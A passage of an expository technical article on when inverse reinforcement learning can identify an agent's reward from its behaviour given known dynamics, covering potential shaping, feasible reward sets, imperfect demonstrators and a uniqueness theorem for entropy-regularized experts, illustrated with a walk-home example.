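# Identifiability of reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning when the dynamics are known

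## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and what it takes as given

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its observed behaviour. The reward is a number that scores each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most of it over time. Biologists have used IRL to study animals, and engineers use it to teach machines tasks such as driving, where demonstrating good behaviour is far easier than writing a scoring rule for it.

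Many different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so behaviour rarely determines a single reward. A man may cycle to work for the exercise or to save the fare, and his route looks the same either way. A reward is identifiable if the behaviour, together with whatever the observer already knows, rules out every other reward. Most methods assume that the observer already knows the dynamics, meaning how actions change the agent's situation. The theory of identifiability is about how far that assumption narrows the set of possible rewards.

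### The model of the expert

Inverse reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses an MDP with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

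Suppose a woman walks home from work each evening and, at a junction, takes either Mill Street past a bakery or Park Street across a square. Either way she then goes home, and the next evening she is at the junction again. The junction, the bakery and the square are states, the two streets are actions, and under $T$ Mill Street leads to the bakery with probability 1. The reward is the pleasure or annoyance each step brings her.

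A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state: at the junction she takes Mill Street on 73 evenings out of 100, say. The discount factor sets the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a pleasure one step away counts for 90% of the same pleasure now, and one ten steps away for about 35%. The value function adds all of this up from a given starting state,

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big],$$

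so that $v$ at the junction measures how good it is for her to be standing there, counting this evening and every later one.

An agent who maximizes this sum and cares about nothing else will typically settle on one action in each state, and a small change in the reward can flip the choice abruptly. Real people are less consistent. Much of the theory therefore assumes an entropy-regularized expert ("expert" being the field's word for the agent under observation), who maximizes reward plus $\lambda$ times the randomness of its own choices:

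$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big],\qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when the expert always does the same thing and largest when it picks evenly at random. To find the best policy under this objective, write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ now and behaving optimally afterwards. Then

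$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}},$$

and the optimal value is $v(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$. The second formula is the softmax rule. Every action has some chance, and better actions have more. If Mill Street is worth 1 more to the woman than Park Street, she takes it 73% of the time when $\lambda=1$, 98% of the time when $\lambda=0.25$ and 56% of the time when $\lambda=4$. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero she turns into the perfect maximizer.

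Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify the bonus for randomness as a rough picture of limited rationality. Their example is a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because the faster plan fails if she misses a connection. Economists derive the same formula without assuming that people value randomness. In the survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person always picks the best action, but some of what makes it best that day, such as rain or a sore foot, is visible only to her. If these private shocks follow an extreme value distribution, an outside observer sees her choose with exactly the softmax probabilities. The observer cannot tell the two explanations apart from her choices alone.

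### Estimation and identification

The inverse problem is to find the reward $r$ given the policy $\pi$, the transition probabilities $T$, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the randomness weight $\lambda$.

In practice, the observer must estimate the policy from a record of states and actions, most simply by counting how often the expert took action $a$ among its visits to state $s$. Cao and colleagues note that this frequency converges to the true $\pi(a\mid s)$ as the record grows, provided that the expert can get from every state to every other. An entropy-regularized expert takes each action with positive probability, so every state-action pair keeps recurring. The same counting recovers $T$. How quickly the estimates converge and how much error a short record leaves are questions of estimation rather than identifiability.

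Identification begins where estimation stops. It concerns what the policy would determine if the observer knew it exactly, and more data does nothing for it. The walk home is enough to see this. Let $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose first that the woman gains 1 whenever she turns into Mill Street, because she likes its trees, and that nothing else matters to her. Now suppose instead that she is indifferent to the streets and gains $1/0.9\approx1.11$ for being at the bakery. The bakery lies one step beyond the junction, so discounting shrinks 1.11 to exactly 1 at the moment of choice. Either way Mill Street is worth 1 more than Park Street, and she takes it with probability 0.73. A hundred evenings of watching would give that number with a standard error of about four percentage points, ten thousand evenings with less than half a point, and no number of evenings would tell the lover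 of trees from the lover of bread. (The two rewards differ by potential shaping, a change of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ that leaves optimal behaviour alone.)

Cao and colleagues explicitly treat estimating the policy from observed actions and inferring the reward from the policy as separate tasks. Studying the second task alone leaves out the errors that finite records introduce into the estimated policy, which carry over into the reward. But if the exact policy cannot determine the reward, that limit holds for every algorithm and every sample size.

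### Four standards of success

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what one wants the reward for. Skalse and Abate make this precise. Let $f$ map each reward to the behaviour it would produce, and let $g$ map each reward to the thing the user wants to compute from it. The use tolerates the ambiguity if any two rewards with $f(r_1)=f(r_2)$ also have $g(r_1)=g(r_2)$. Different choices of $g$ then give different standards of success, and four of them cover most of what people ask of IRL, strongest first:

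1. Exact recovery: the method finds the expert's reward, number for number.
2. Recovery up to a constant: every compatible reward equals the true one plus a single number added everywhere.
3. Transfer: every compatible reward predicts the right behaviour under other dynamics that the user cares about.
4. Imitation: every compatible reward yields the right behaviour in the environment where the observer watched the expert.

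Behaviour alone can identify a reward function up to an additive constant at best. In an infinite-horizon discounted problem, adding a number $c$ to every reward raises the value of every state by $c/(1-\gamma)$ but changes no decision, so recovery up to a constant is usually good enough. Cao and colleagues point out that determining the constant would require directly observing the expert's reward or value in at least one state.

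Transfer is a weaker requirement than recovery up to a constant because it concerns only some alternative environments. If it were required for every possible transition law, the two would be equivalent, at least for an entropy-regularized expert with a real choice in each state. Even the weaker requirement can fail badly. Suppose the bakery moves to Park Street. The tree lover still takes Mill Street 73% of the time, but the bread lover now takes it 27% of the time. An observer who had inferred the wrong reward would have predicted perfectly before the move and poorly after it.

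Imitation is the least demanding use of IRL, and it doesn't require finding the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. Twenty years later, Skalse and Abate proved the general version of this result for the three models of behaviour used in most of the literature: perfect optimality, the entropy-regularized expert, and the similar "Boltzmann-rational" expert, who applies the softmax rule to action values that include no entropy bonus. Under all three, the ambiguity in the reward is harmless if the learned reward is used in the environment it was learned in, but transfer to other environments is not guaranteed.

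### Copying someone and knowing what they want

If the only aim were imitation, one could copy the expert's policy directly without inferring a reward. The standard argument for IRL is that a reward transfers better to new conditions than a policy does. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that a slight change in the transition noise is likely to make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward remains valid and at most needs extending to new states. This is true of the expert's actual reward but, as the bakery example shows, not of every reward that fits the expert's behaviour, which is much of the reason identifiability matters in practice.

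Economists face this gap when they estimate preferences to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study of the Danish car market by Gillingham and colleagues. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that economists cannot learn from past data what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the high tax, then computed how the market would settle under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. This forecast depends on the estimated preferences still holding under the new taxes. If several sets of preferences fit the old data equally well and the study picked the wrong one, the forecast could be wrong and the old data would not reveal the error.

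Other uses require less. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 model of route preferences for Google Maps. It has 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. It recommends routes on the same road network where people made those trips, so something close to imitation is enough for much of the task.

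Learning the reward can also be a goal in itself, as when one wants to elicit a person's preferences (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In work on AI safety this is often the main goal. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes an approach to controlling AI in which a system infers its user's preferences from what the user says and does, then tries to improve the world according to those preferences. Such a system would do things the user never did, in circumstances the user never met. Skalse and Abate, who write mainly with this purpose in mind, note that the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's true ones if the aim is imitation, but that this matters if the aim is to understand the demonstrator.

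### Where the problem came from

Control engineers asked the question first. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) took a rule for steering a system and asked for "all performance indices" (costs, or rewards with the sign reversed) under which that rule would be optimal. He gave a complete answer for linear systems with fixed coefficients, one control variable, measurable states and quadratic costs.

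Economists came separately to the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour in the 1970s. Cao and colleagues trace this work from Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 work on static choices to Sargent's 1978 study of labour demand over time, and they emphasize Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules depend on their circumstances. A pattern fitted to past behaviour may no longer hold once a government changes those circumstances, so a forecaster needs to know the underlying preferences. Estimating such preferences from choices came to be called structural estimation. John Rust's 1987 model extended it to sequences of decisions and, with the private shocks described above, produced the softmax rule.

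In machine learning, the problem dates from Russell's three-page extended abstract *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). It cites Sargent's labour paper and a paper by Rust, so the link to economics was there from the start, although the two fields then developed largely apart. Ng and Russell formalized the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They characterized the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal, identified the size of that set as the key difficulty, and proposed heuristics for choosing one reward from it. Two of their three algorithms assume that the observer knows the whole policy, and the third uses a finite set of observed trajectories.

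### What "known dynamics" covers

Ramachandran and Amir define IRL as learning a reward "given the dynamics of the system and the behaviour of an expert", so their definition assumes that the dynamics are known.

The first thing taken as given is the transition probabilities $T$. Calling them known means that the observer knows how the world responds to actions and that the expert believes the same thing. The first claim is often reasonable, because the record of the expert's behaviour also shows what followed each action. Economists call the second claim rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption. For example, if the woman has not heard that the bakery closed last week, her walk down Mill Street reflects both her tastes and her mistaken belief that it is open.

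Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the discount factor $\gamma$ as known too, although it does not appear in the observed data. In the walk home, $\gamma$ sets how much a reward at the next stop counts relative to one on the way, and an observer who assumed 0.5 instead of 0.9 would infer a reward of 2 for the bakery to explain the same habit. Skalse and Abate find that even mild errors in $\gamma$ or $T$ can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

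Tasks with several steps also need labels. If the woman must collect a parcel before going home, her position alone does not show whether she already has it. A labelling function marks which events, such as "parcel collected", are true in which states or transitions. Methods that assume a labelled MDP take this function as given.

Cao and colleagues also take the weight $\lambda$ as known, although, unlike their other assumptions, it describes the expert rather than the world.

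One can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis servers, whose reward is almost certainly 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. By assuming this reward and restricting the form the beliefs could take, the researchers could infer how the servers thought their choice of serve affected their chances of winning.

Inverse reinforcement learning has to take some quantities as given because a policy contains far fewer independent numbers than the decision process behind it. With 100 states and 4 actions, an exactly known policy provides 300 independent numbers, three for each state, because the four probabilities sum to 1. The transition probabilities $T$ contain 39,600 free numbers and the reward another 400. Taking $T$ and $\gamma$ as known removes nearly all of the unknowns, but 400 rewards must still be inferred from 300 numbers.

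## What a perfectly optimal policy reveals about the reward

In the simplest version of the inverse problem, the expert always acts optimally, the observer knows the expert's action in every state, and the reward depends only on the state. Ng and Russell solved this case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their solution is a set of linear inequalities, and the expert's policy is optimal under any reward that satisfies them.

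### The Ng and Russell inequalities

Write the reward as a vector $R$ with one entry per state. For each action $a$, let $T_a$ be the matrix whose entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is $T(s'\mid s,a)$, so that every row sums to 1. The expert takes one action in each state, and we can relabel the actions so that this one has the name $a_1$ everywhere, even if $a_1$ means turning left in one state and stopping in another. An expert who follows the policy forever has the value

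$$V = R+\gamma T_{a_1}V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=(I-\gamma T_{a_1})^{-1}R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because $\gamma<1$. It equals the sum $I+\gamma T_{a_1}+\gamma^2T_{a_1}^2+\dots$, which counts the discounted visits the expert will make to each state from each starting point.

The policy is optimal exactly when switching to another action in some state would never help. The reward $R(s)$ is the same whichever action the expert takes in $s$, so only the value of the next state matters, and the condition is $T_{a_1}V\ge T_aV$ in every row. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gets this far from Bellman's optimality condition. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives the result as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* states it: for every action $a$ other than $a_1$,

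$$(T_{a_1}-T_a)(I-\gamma T_{a_1})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0.$$

The coefficients to the left of $R$ depend only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. An observer who knows both can compute the coefficients, so the inequalities are linear in the unknown reward. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 300 inequalities. If the observer did not know $T$, unknown probabilities would multiply unknown rewards and the problem would no longer be linear.

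The rewards that satisfy the inequalities form a convex cone, so doubling a compatible reward or adding two of them gives another compatible reward. The cone contains every constant reward, including $R=0$, because the rows of $T_{a_1}-T_a$ sum to zero. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so these rewards are compatible with any behaviour. Ng and Russell called the abundance of compatible rewards degeneracy. Because the constraints are linear, a linear program can quickly pick out one reward by a further criterion, such as how sharply it separates the expert's policy from the alternatives, but the observer has to choose that criterion, since the data don't determine it.

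### Two states, two actions

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Both work with certainty. The expert stays in A and moves from B to A. The expert's action then leads to A from either state and the other action leads to B from either state, so

$$T_{a_1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_a=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V(A)=\frac{R(A)}{1-\gamma},\qquad V(B)=R(B)+\frac{\gamma R(A)}{1-\gamma}.$$

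Both rows of the condition reduce to $V(A)-V(B)\ge0$. Subtracting the two values, the terms in $\gamma$ cancel and leave $R(A)\ge R(B)$.

We learn only that A is at least as good as B for the expert, not how much better it is. The reward could be 1 in A and 0 in B, 0 in A and −1 in B, 1,000 in A and 999.99 in B, or 0 everywhere.

Chance can reveal something about strength, and then the dynamics matter a great deal. Take the woman walking home, and suppose that she now always chooses Mill Street, that the bakery there is open on 80% of evenings, and that the reward depends only on where she ends up. Every route leads back to the junction the next evening, so the later rewards cancel and the condition is

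$$0.8\,R(\text{open})+0.2\,R(\text{closed})\ \ge\ R(\text{square}).$$

If we fix the scale by setting the closed bakery at 0 and the square at 1, the open bakery must be worth at least 1.25 to her. An observer who thought the bakery opened on only 40% of evenings would conclude from the same choice that it was worth at least 2.5. The two bounds differ only because they are calculated with different beliefs about the dynamics.

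### Rewards that also depend on the action

Ng and Russell's state-only rewards rule out a taste for the journey itself, such as the woman's liking for trees. With a reward $r(s,a)$, the condition for optimality is that no action has a positive advantage, meaning that taking the action once and then returning to the expert's policy is never better than following the policy throughout. This is how *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines the compatible set. Rearranging the definition gives a recipe for every reward in it:

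$$r(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-g(s,a),\qquad g(s,a)\ge0,\quad g(s,a_1)=0.$$

Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state and any non-negative gap $g$ for each action the expert does not take. With 100 states and 4 actions that makes 100 free values and 300 free gaps, as many as there are rewards to find. An optimal policy therefore does not fix even one of the 400 rewards. In fact, the rewards for the actions the expert takes can be any numbers whatever, provided the rewards for the other actions are low enough. (An expert whose choices are noisy reveals the sizes of the gaps through how often it takes the worse actions, which is why noise helps.)

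Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a sharper version for rewards that also depend on the next state. They assume a "maximally supportive" expert, who takes every optimal action with positive probability. Any action the expert never takes must then be strictly worse, so its gap is strictly positive. This assumption removes $R=0$ from the compatible set whenever the expert avoids some action, but it removes little else, since a reward a billion times smaller than the true one is still compatible.

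All of this assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. A perfect expert may never visit some states, so a record of its behaviour doesn't show what it would do there. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in unvisited states is then effectively unconstrained, except that the reward for entering them may have to compensate. Suppose the expert always stays in A, where it gets a reward of 0, and has never been seen in B. With $\gamma=0.9$, B could give a reward of 100 on every step, a discounted total of 1,000, as long as the reward for moving from A to B is −900 or lower.

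### Rescaling, potential shaping and next-state redistribution

Multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies all values by the same number without changing their order. Part of the ambiguity is therefore scale, which the observer can never learn from a perfect expert.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Attach a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and change the reward for every transition to

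$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along any path $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$, the discounted added terms are $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$, $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. Each term cancels part of the next, so in the limit they sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This sum depends only on where the expert starts, so the added terms cannot change the ranking of policies. If the task has an end state, $\Phi$ must be zero there for the sum to equal $-\Phi(s_0)$. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ is the same in every state.

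The shaped reward can look very different from the original. In the two-state example, let the expert receive a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, with $\gamma=0.9$, and take $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=5$. The shaped reward is still 1 for staying in A, but it is 5.5 for moving from A to B, $-0.5$ for staying in B and $-5$ for moving back to A. Although moving from A to B has the largest immediate reward, staying in A forever is worth 10, while leaving, coming straight back and then staying is worth $5.5-4.5+8.1=9.1$. Both values are the same as under the original reward.

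In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied the transformation because designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, and some bonuses cause bugs. For example, a bonus for getting closer to a goal, with no matching penalty for moving away, rewards an agent for going in circles. Ng and colleagues traced such bugs to bonuses that do not have the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Conversely, they proved that without further assumptions about the environment, any transformation other than shaping and positive rescaling can change the optimal policy.

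One more kind of ambiguity appears when the reward depends on the next state. The expert chooses an action before knowing where it will lead, so only the average reward over next states,

$$\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s,a,s'),$$

affects the choice. Skalse and colleagues call any change that keeps these averages fixed "$S'$-redistribution", or next-state redistribution. Suppose the woman gains 1 when she turns into Mill Street and finds the bakery open and 0 when she finds it closed. With the bakery open on 80% of evenings, the average is 0.8. A woman who gains 0 from an open bakery and 4 from a closed one has the same average, since $0.2\times4=0.8$, and will behave identically. The reward for a transition that never happens can be anything at all.

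### One environment or every environment

Rescaling and shaping preserve optimal behaviour under any transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor stays the same. The shaping terms cancel along each path, whatever $T$ is. Redistribution and the free gaps $g$ carry no such guarantee, because their definitions depend on $T$. Watching an optimal expert in one known environment leaves all of these ambiguities unresolved, and the last two can make a reward inferred there fail under different dynamics.

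The tree lover and the bread lover from the walk home choose different streets once the bakery moves to Park Street, because their rewards differ by potential shaping only on the transitions that were possible before the move. Full shaping of the tree lover's reward would give 1.11 at the bakery, as the bread lover's reward does, and also −1 for arriving at the bakery by Park Street. No one could arrive that way while the bakery stood on Mill Street, so the −1 had no effect and the bread lover's reward could omit it. After the move, a woman with the fully shaped reward would still prefer Mill Street by exactly 1, but the bread lover, whose reward lacks the −1, prefers Park Street.

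For the same reason, averaging out the next state and keeping only $r(s,a)$ loses information. Skalse and Abate point out that the averaged reward is equivalent to the original only for the transition function used in the averaging.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities change at all, redistribution under the old probabilities can give that action any average reward under the new ones. If the probabilities change for every action in every state, any policy could look optimal. In the bakery example, let $x$ and $y$ be the rewards for finding it open and closed, and let the opening rate rise from 80% to 90%. The observer knows that $0.8x+0.2y=0.8$. Setting $x=-200.8$ and $y=807.2$ satisfies this equation and makes the new average, $0.9x+0.1y$, equal −100. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions give two independent equations.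 Smaller changes in the dynamics require more extreme rewards, though, so an observer who can limit the size of plausible rewards can rule out the most extreme cases. The theorem also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state.

Transfer can fail even for rewards that depend only on the state. It works in the two-state example because any reward with $R(A)>R(B)$ is a rescaled and shifted copy of any other, so they all have the same optimal policies under any dynamics. But suppose there is a third state C, and the expert can move from any state to any other. The expert goes to A and stays there. The inequalities require only that $R(A)\ge R(B)$ and $R(A)\ge R(C)$, which leaves B and C unranked. If A becomes unavailable, the observer cannot predict where the expert will go.

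Imitating the expert in the original environment remains safe, but only if one finds an optimal policy for the learned reward. Skalse and colleagues show that a maximally supportive optimal policy narrows down the reward exactly as much as the full set of optimal policies does. It therefore reveals which policies are optimal, but not how the suboptimal ones rank, so a learning algorithm that stops short of the optimum has no such guarantee. Suppose the expert always chooses state A over states B and C. One compatible reward might put B just below A and C far below both, and another might swap B and C. An agent that trains on the wrong one and settles for second best could end up in the worst state.

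### Estimating the whole compatible set

One response to this ambiguity is to return the entire set of compatible rewards, called the feasible reward set, and let the user choose among them. Errors in the estimated policy or transition probabilities move the boundaries of this set. For example, if the observer estimates the bakery's opening rate at 75% instead of 80%, the lower bound on the value of an open bakery rises from 1.25 to 1.33.

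Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data it takes to get the set right to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and a fixed length of $H$ steps, they proved that any algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big)$$

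samples in the worst case. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the requirement, and in a large problem so, nearly, does doubling the number of states. They also showed that a simple strategy of sampling uniformly achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so a cleverer method has little left to gain in the worst case.

Uniform sampling requires access to every state and action, which a fixed record of past behaviour does not give. Earlier definitions of the set of compatible rewards also require the expert's policy in every state, as *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) considers a record that misses at least one state at every stage of the task. The expert might do anything in the missing states, so a reward is certain to be compatible only if it makes all actions there equally good. Rewards that meet this condition have a trivial form, and the paper concludes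 that the older set is not an interesting target for learning from such data.

### Experts who are known to be imperfect

A perfect expert shows that A is at least as good as B, but not by how much. An imperfect expert's behavior gives an upper bound on the gap if the observer knows how imperfect the expert is. Suppose that in the three-state example a second person starts in B and stays there, and we know that this policy's average discounted reward is at most 0.09 below the best policy's. With $\gamma=0.9$ this difference is $0.9\,(R(A)-R(B))$, so the gap between A and B is at most 0.1.

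*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) analyses this combination of one optimal expert and several weaker ones. Estimating the set of compatible rewards with this extra information takes more samples than with a single expert, but uniform sampling remains the best possible strategy when the weaker experts perform close enough to the optimal one.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert altogether. Each of their $K$ demonstrators comes with a declared bound $\epsilon^k$ on how far it falls short of the best policy. They describe a demonstrator by its occupancy $d^k(s,a)$, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair, so that its average reward is the sum of $r(s,a)\,d^k(s,a)$, written $r\cdot d^k$. A reward is compatible if some function $v$ satisfies

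$$v(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a,\qquad (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0\cdot v-r\cdot d^k\ \le\ \epsilon^k\ \text{ for all } k,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The left-hand condition makes $v$ an upper limit on what any policy can earn, and the right-hand one requires each demonstrator to come within its bound of that limit. Both are linear in $r$ and $v$, so the problem keeps the form that Ng and Russell gave it. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1.

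Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink. It certainly shrinks if the new demonstrator's bound is smaller than the share of time it spends on state-action pairs no one has visited before, divided by the number of pairs already visited. With 50 pairs visited and a new demonstrator who spends 20% of the time elsewhere, the bound must be below 0.004. This is not very strict, since under their normalization the average reward in a problem with 400 pairs is only 0.0025.

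Kim and colleagues then measure how close the set is to the one a perfect expert would have given. For each reward left in the set, they consider how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy under that reward, and they take the largest gap. One of their guarantees is that this gap is small if the bounds are small and some weighted mixture of the demonstrators spends its time much as the optimal policy does.

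The more surprising guarantee does not require any demonstrator to be near optimal. Take a bad reward $\tilde r$, under which the optimal policy $d^\star$ loses more than $\delta$. Suppose $d^\star$ is optimal under some good reward $r'$, and some demonstrator $k$ loses at least $\epsilon^k-\delta$ under $r'$, so its bound is nearly tight. Suppose also that $d^\star$ outperforms this demonstrator by more under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$. Then under $\tilde r$ the demonstrator trails $d^\star$ by more than $\epsilon^k-\delta$, and $d^\star$ trails the best policy by more than $\delta$. The demonstrator's total loss therefore exceeds $\epsilon^k$, so its constraint rules out $\tilde r$. If this holds for every bad reward, the gap is at most $\delta$, and a finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

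The argument depends heavily on the declared bounds, which exclude nothing if they are too loose and may exclude the true reward if they are too tight. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may not be available in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance.

The experiments use synthetic demonstrators with deliberate gaps in their knowledge. In a 20 × 20 grid with 20 teleporting shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. Going from 1 demonstrator to 20 cut the shortfall of the optimal policy under the learned reward from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to the pooled data, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. In the second test, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B,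 was trained to judge chains of arithmetic tool calls from five demonstrators who each knew one tool. It ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five, compared with an average of 32% for the maximum-entropy method. A constant reward would score 50%.

These guarantees apply to the environment in which the demonstrators acted. Even when the gap is zero, the set contains a constant reward, because every demonstrator is optimal under it. To select a useful reward from the set, Kim and colleagues therefore maximize the difference between the demonstrators' average return and the return of a policy they assume to be much worse.

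## What a noisily optimal policy reveals: one free number per state

The behaviour of a perfect expert determines neither its value function $v$ nor the gap $g$ by which each action it avoids falls short of the best one. An entropy-regularized expert takes every action with positive probability, and these probabilities determine the gaps. If a driver with $\lambda=1$ takes the motorway nine times in ten and the back road otherwise, the motorway is worth $\log 9\approx2.2$ more to her, counting both the drive and everything that follows.

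That leaves the value function $v$. Cao and colleagues proved that the policy gives no information about it at all.

### One reward for every value function

Fix the transition probabilities $T$, the discount factor $\gamma<1$, the randomness weight $\lambda$ and a policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues states that for every function $v$ from states to numbers there is exactly one reward under which $\pi$ is the optimal policy and $v$ is the optimal value:

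$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s).$$

This is the recipe for the perfect expert, except that the observer can now calculate the gap, $g(s,a) = -\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The gap is positive even for the expert's most likely action, because $v$ includes the bonus for randomness and the immediate reward does not.

The proof has two halves. Suppose first that some reward $r$ has optimal policy $\pi$ and optimal value $v$. Because $v(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, the softmax rule simplifies to $\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-v(s))/\lambda}$. Taking logarithms gives

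$$\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-v(s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-v(s),$$

and solving for $r$ gives the formula. So at most one reward goes with each $v$.

For the other half, pick any $v$, define $r$ by the formula and check that $v$ really is the optimal value under this reward. If $v$ were the value of the next state, action $a$ would be worth

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')=v(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

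Substituting these action values into $\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q/\lambda}$ gives $v(s)+\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)$, which equals $v(s)$ because the probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ satisfies the equation for the optimal value.

Could another function satisfy it too? Let $V$ be the true optimal value under $r$, and let $d(s)=(V(s)-v(s))/\lambda$. Substituting the formula for $r$ into the equation for $V$ leaves

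$$e^{d(s)}=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s')\Big).$$

Let $D$ be the largest value of $d$ in any state. No average of $d$ can exceed $D$, so the right-hand side is at most $e^{\gamma D}$. In a state where $d=D$, this means $D\le\gamma D$, and since $\gamma<1$, $D$ cannot be positive. The same argument shows that the smallest value of $d$ cannot be negative. Hence $d=0$ everywhere and $V=v$. The softmax rule then gives $\pi$, which completes the proof.

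Economists had this result earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) credits it to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar, who worked with the private-shock model of choice. In Kang's version, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by $\Phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$ for some function $\Phi$, which is potential shaping averaged over the next state. The rewards of the tree lover and the bread lover on the walk home differ in this way. The junction has the same value for both women, but the bakery is worth 1.11 more to the bread lover.

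The theorem also provides a reward for every policy with positive probabilities, even that of someone who makes every decision by rolling dice. So a perfect fit in one environment is no evidence that the person was maximizing anything.

### What the policy does pin down

With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S||A|$ unknown rewards. The policy supplies $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $|S|$ free numbers, one per state. In a problem with 100 states, these are the 100 values $v(s)$. One combination of them only adds a constant to every reward, which doesn't change the optimal policy. The other 99 can affect which policy is optimal once the dynamics change.

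The numbers that the policy does supply are comparisons between actions in the same state. For two actions $a$ and $b$,

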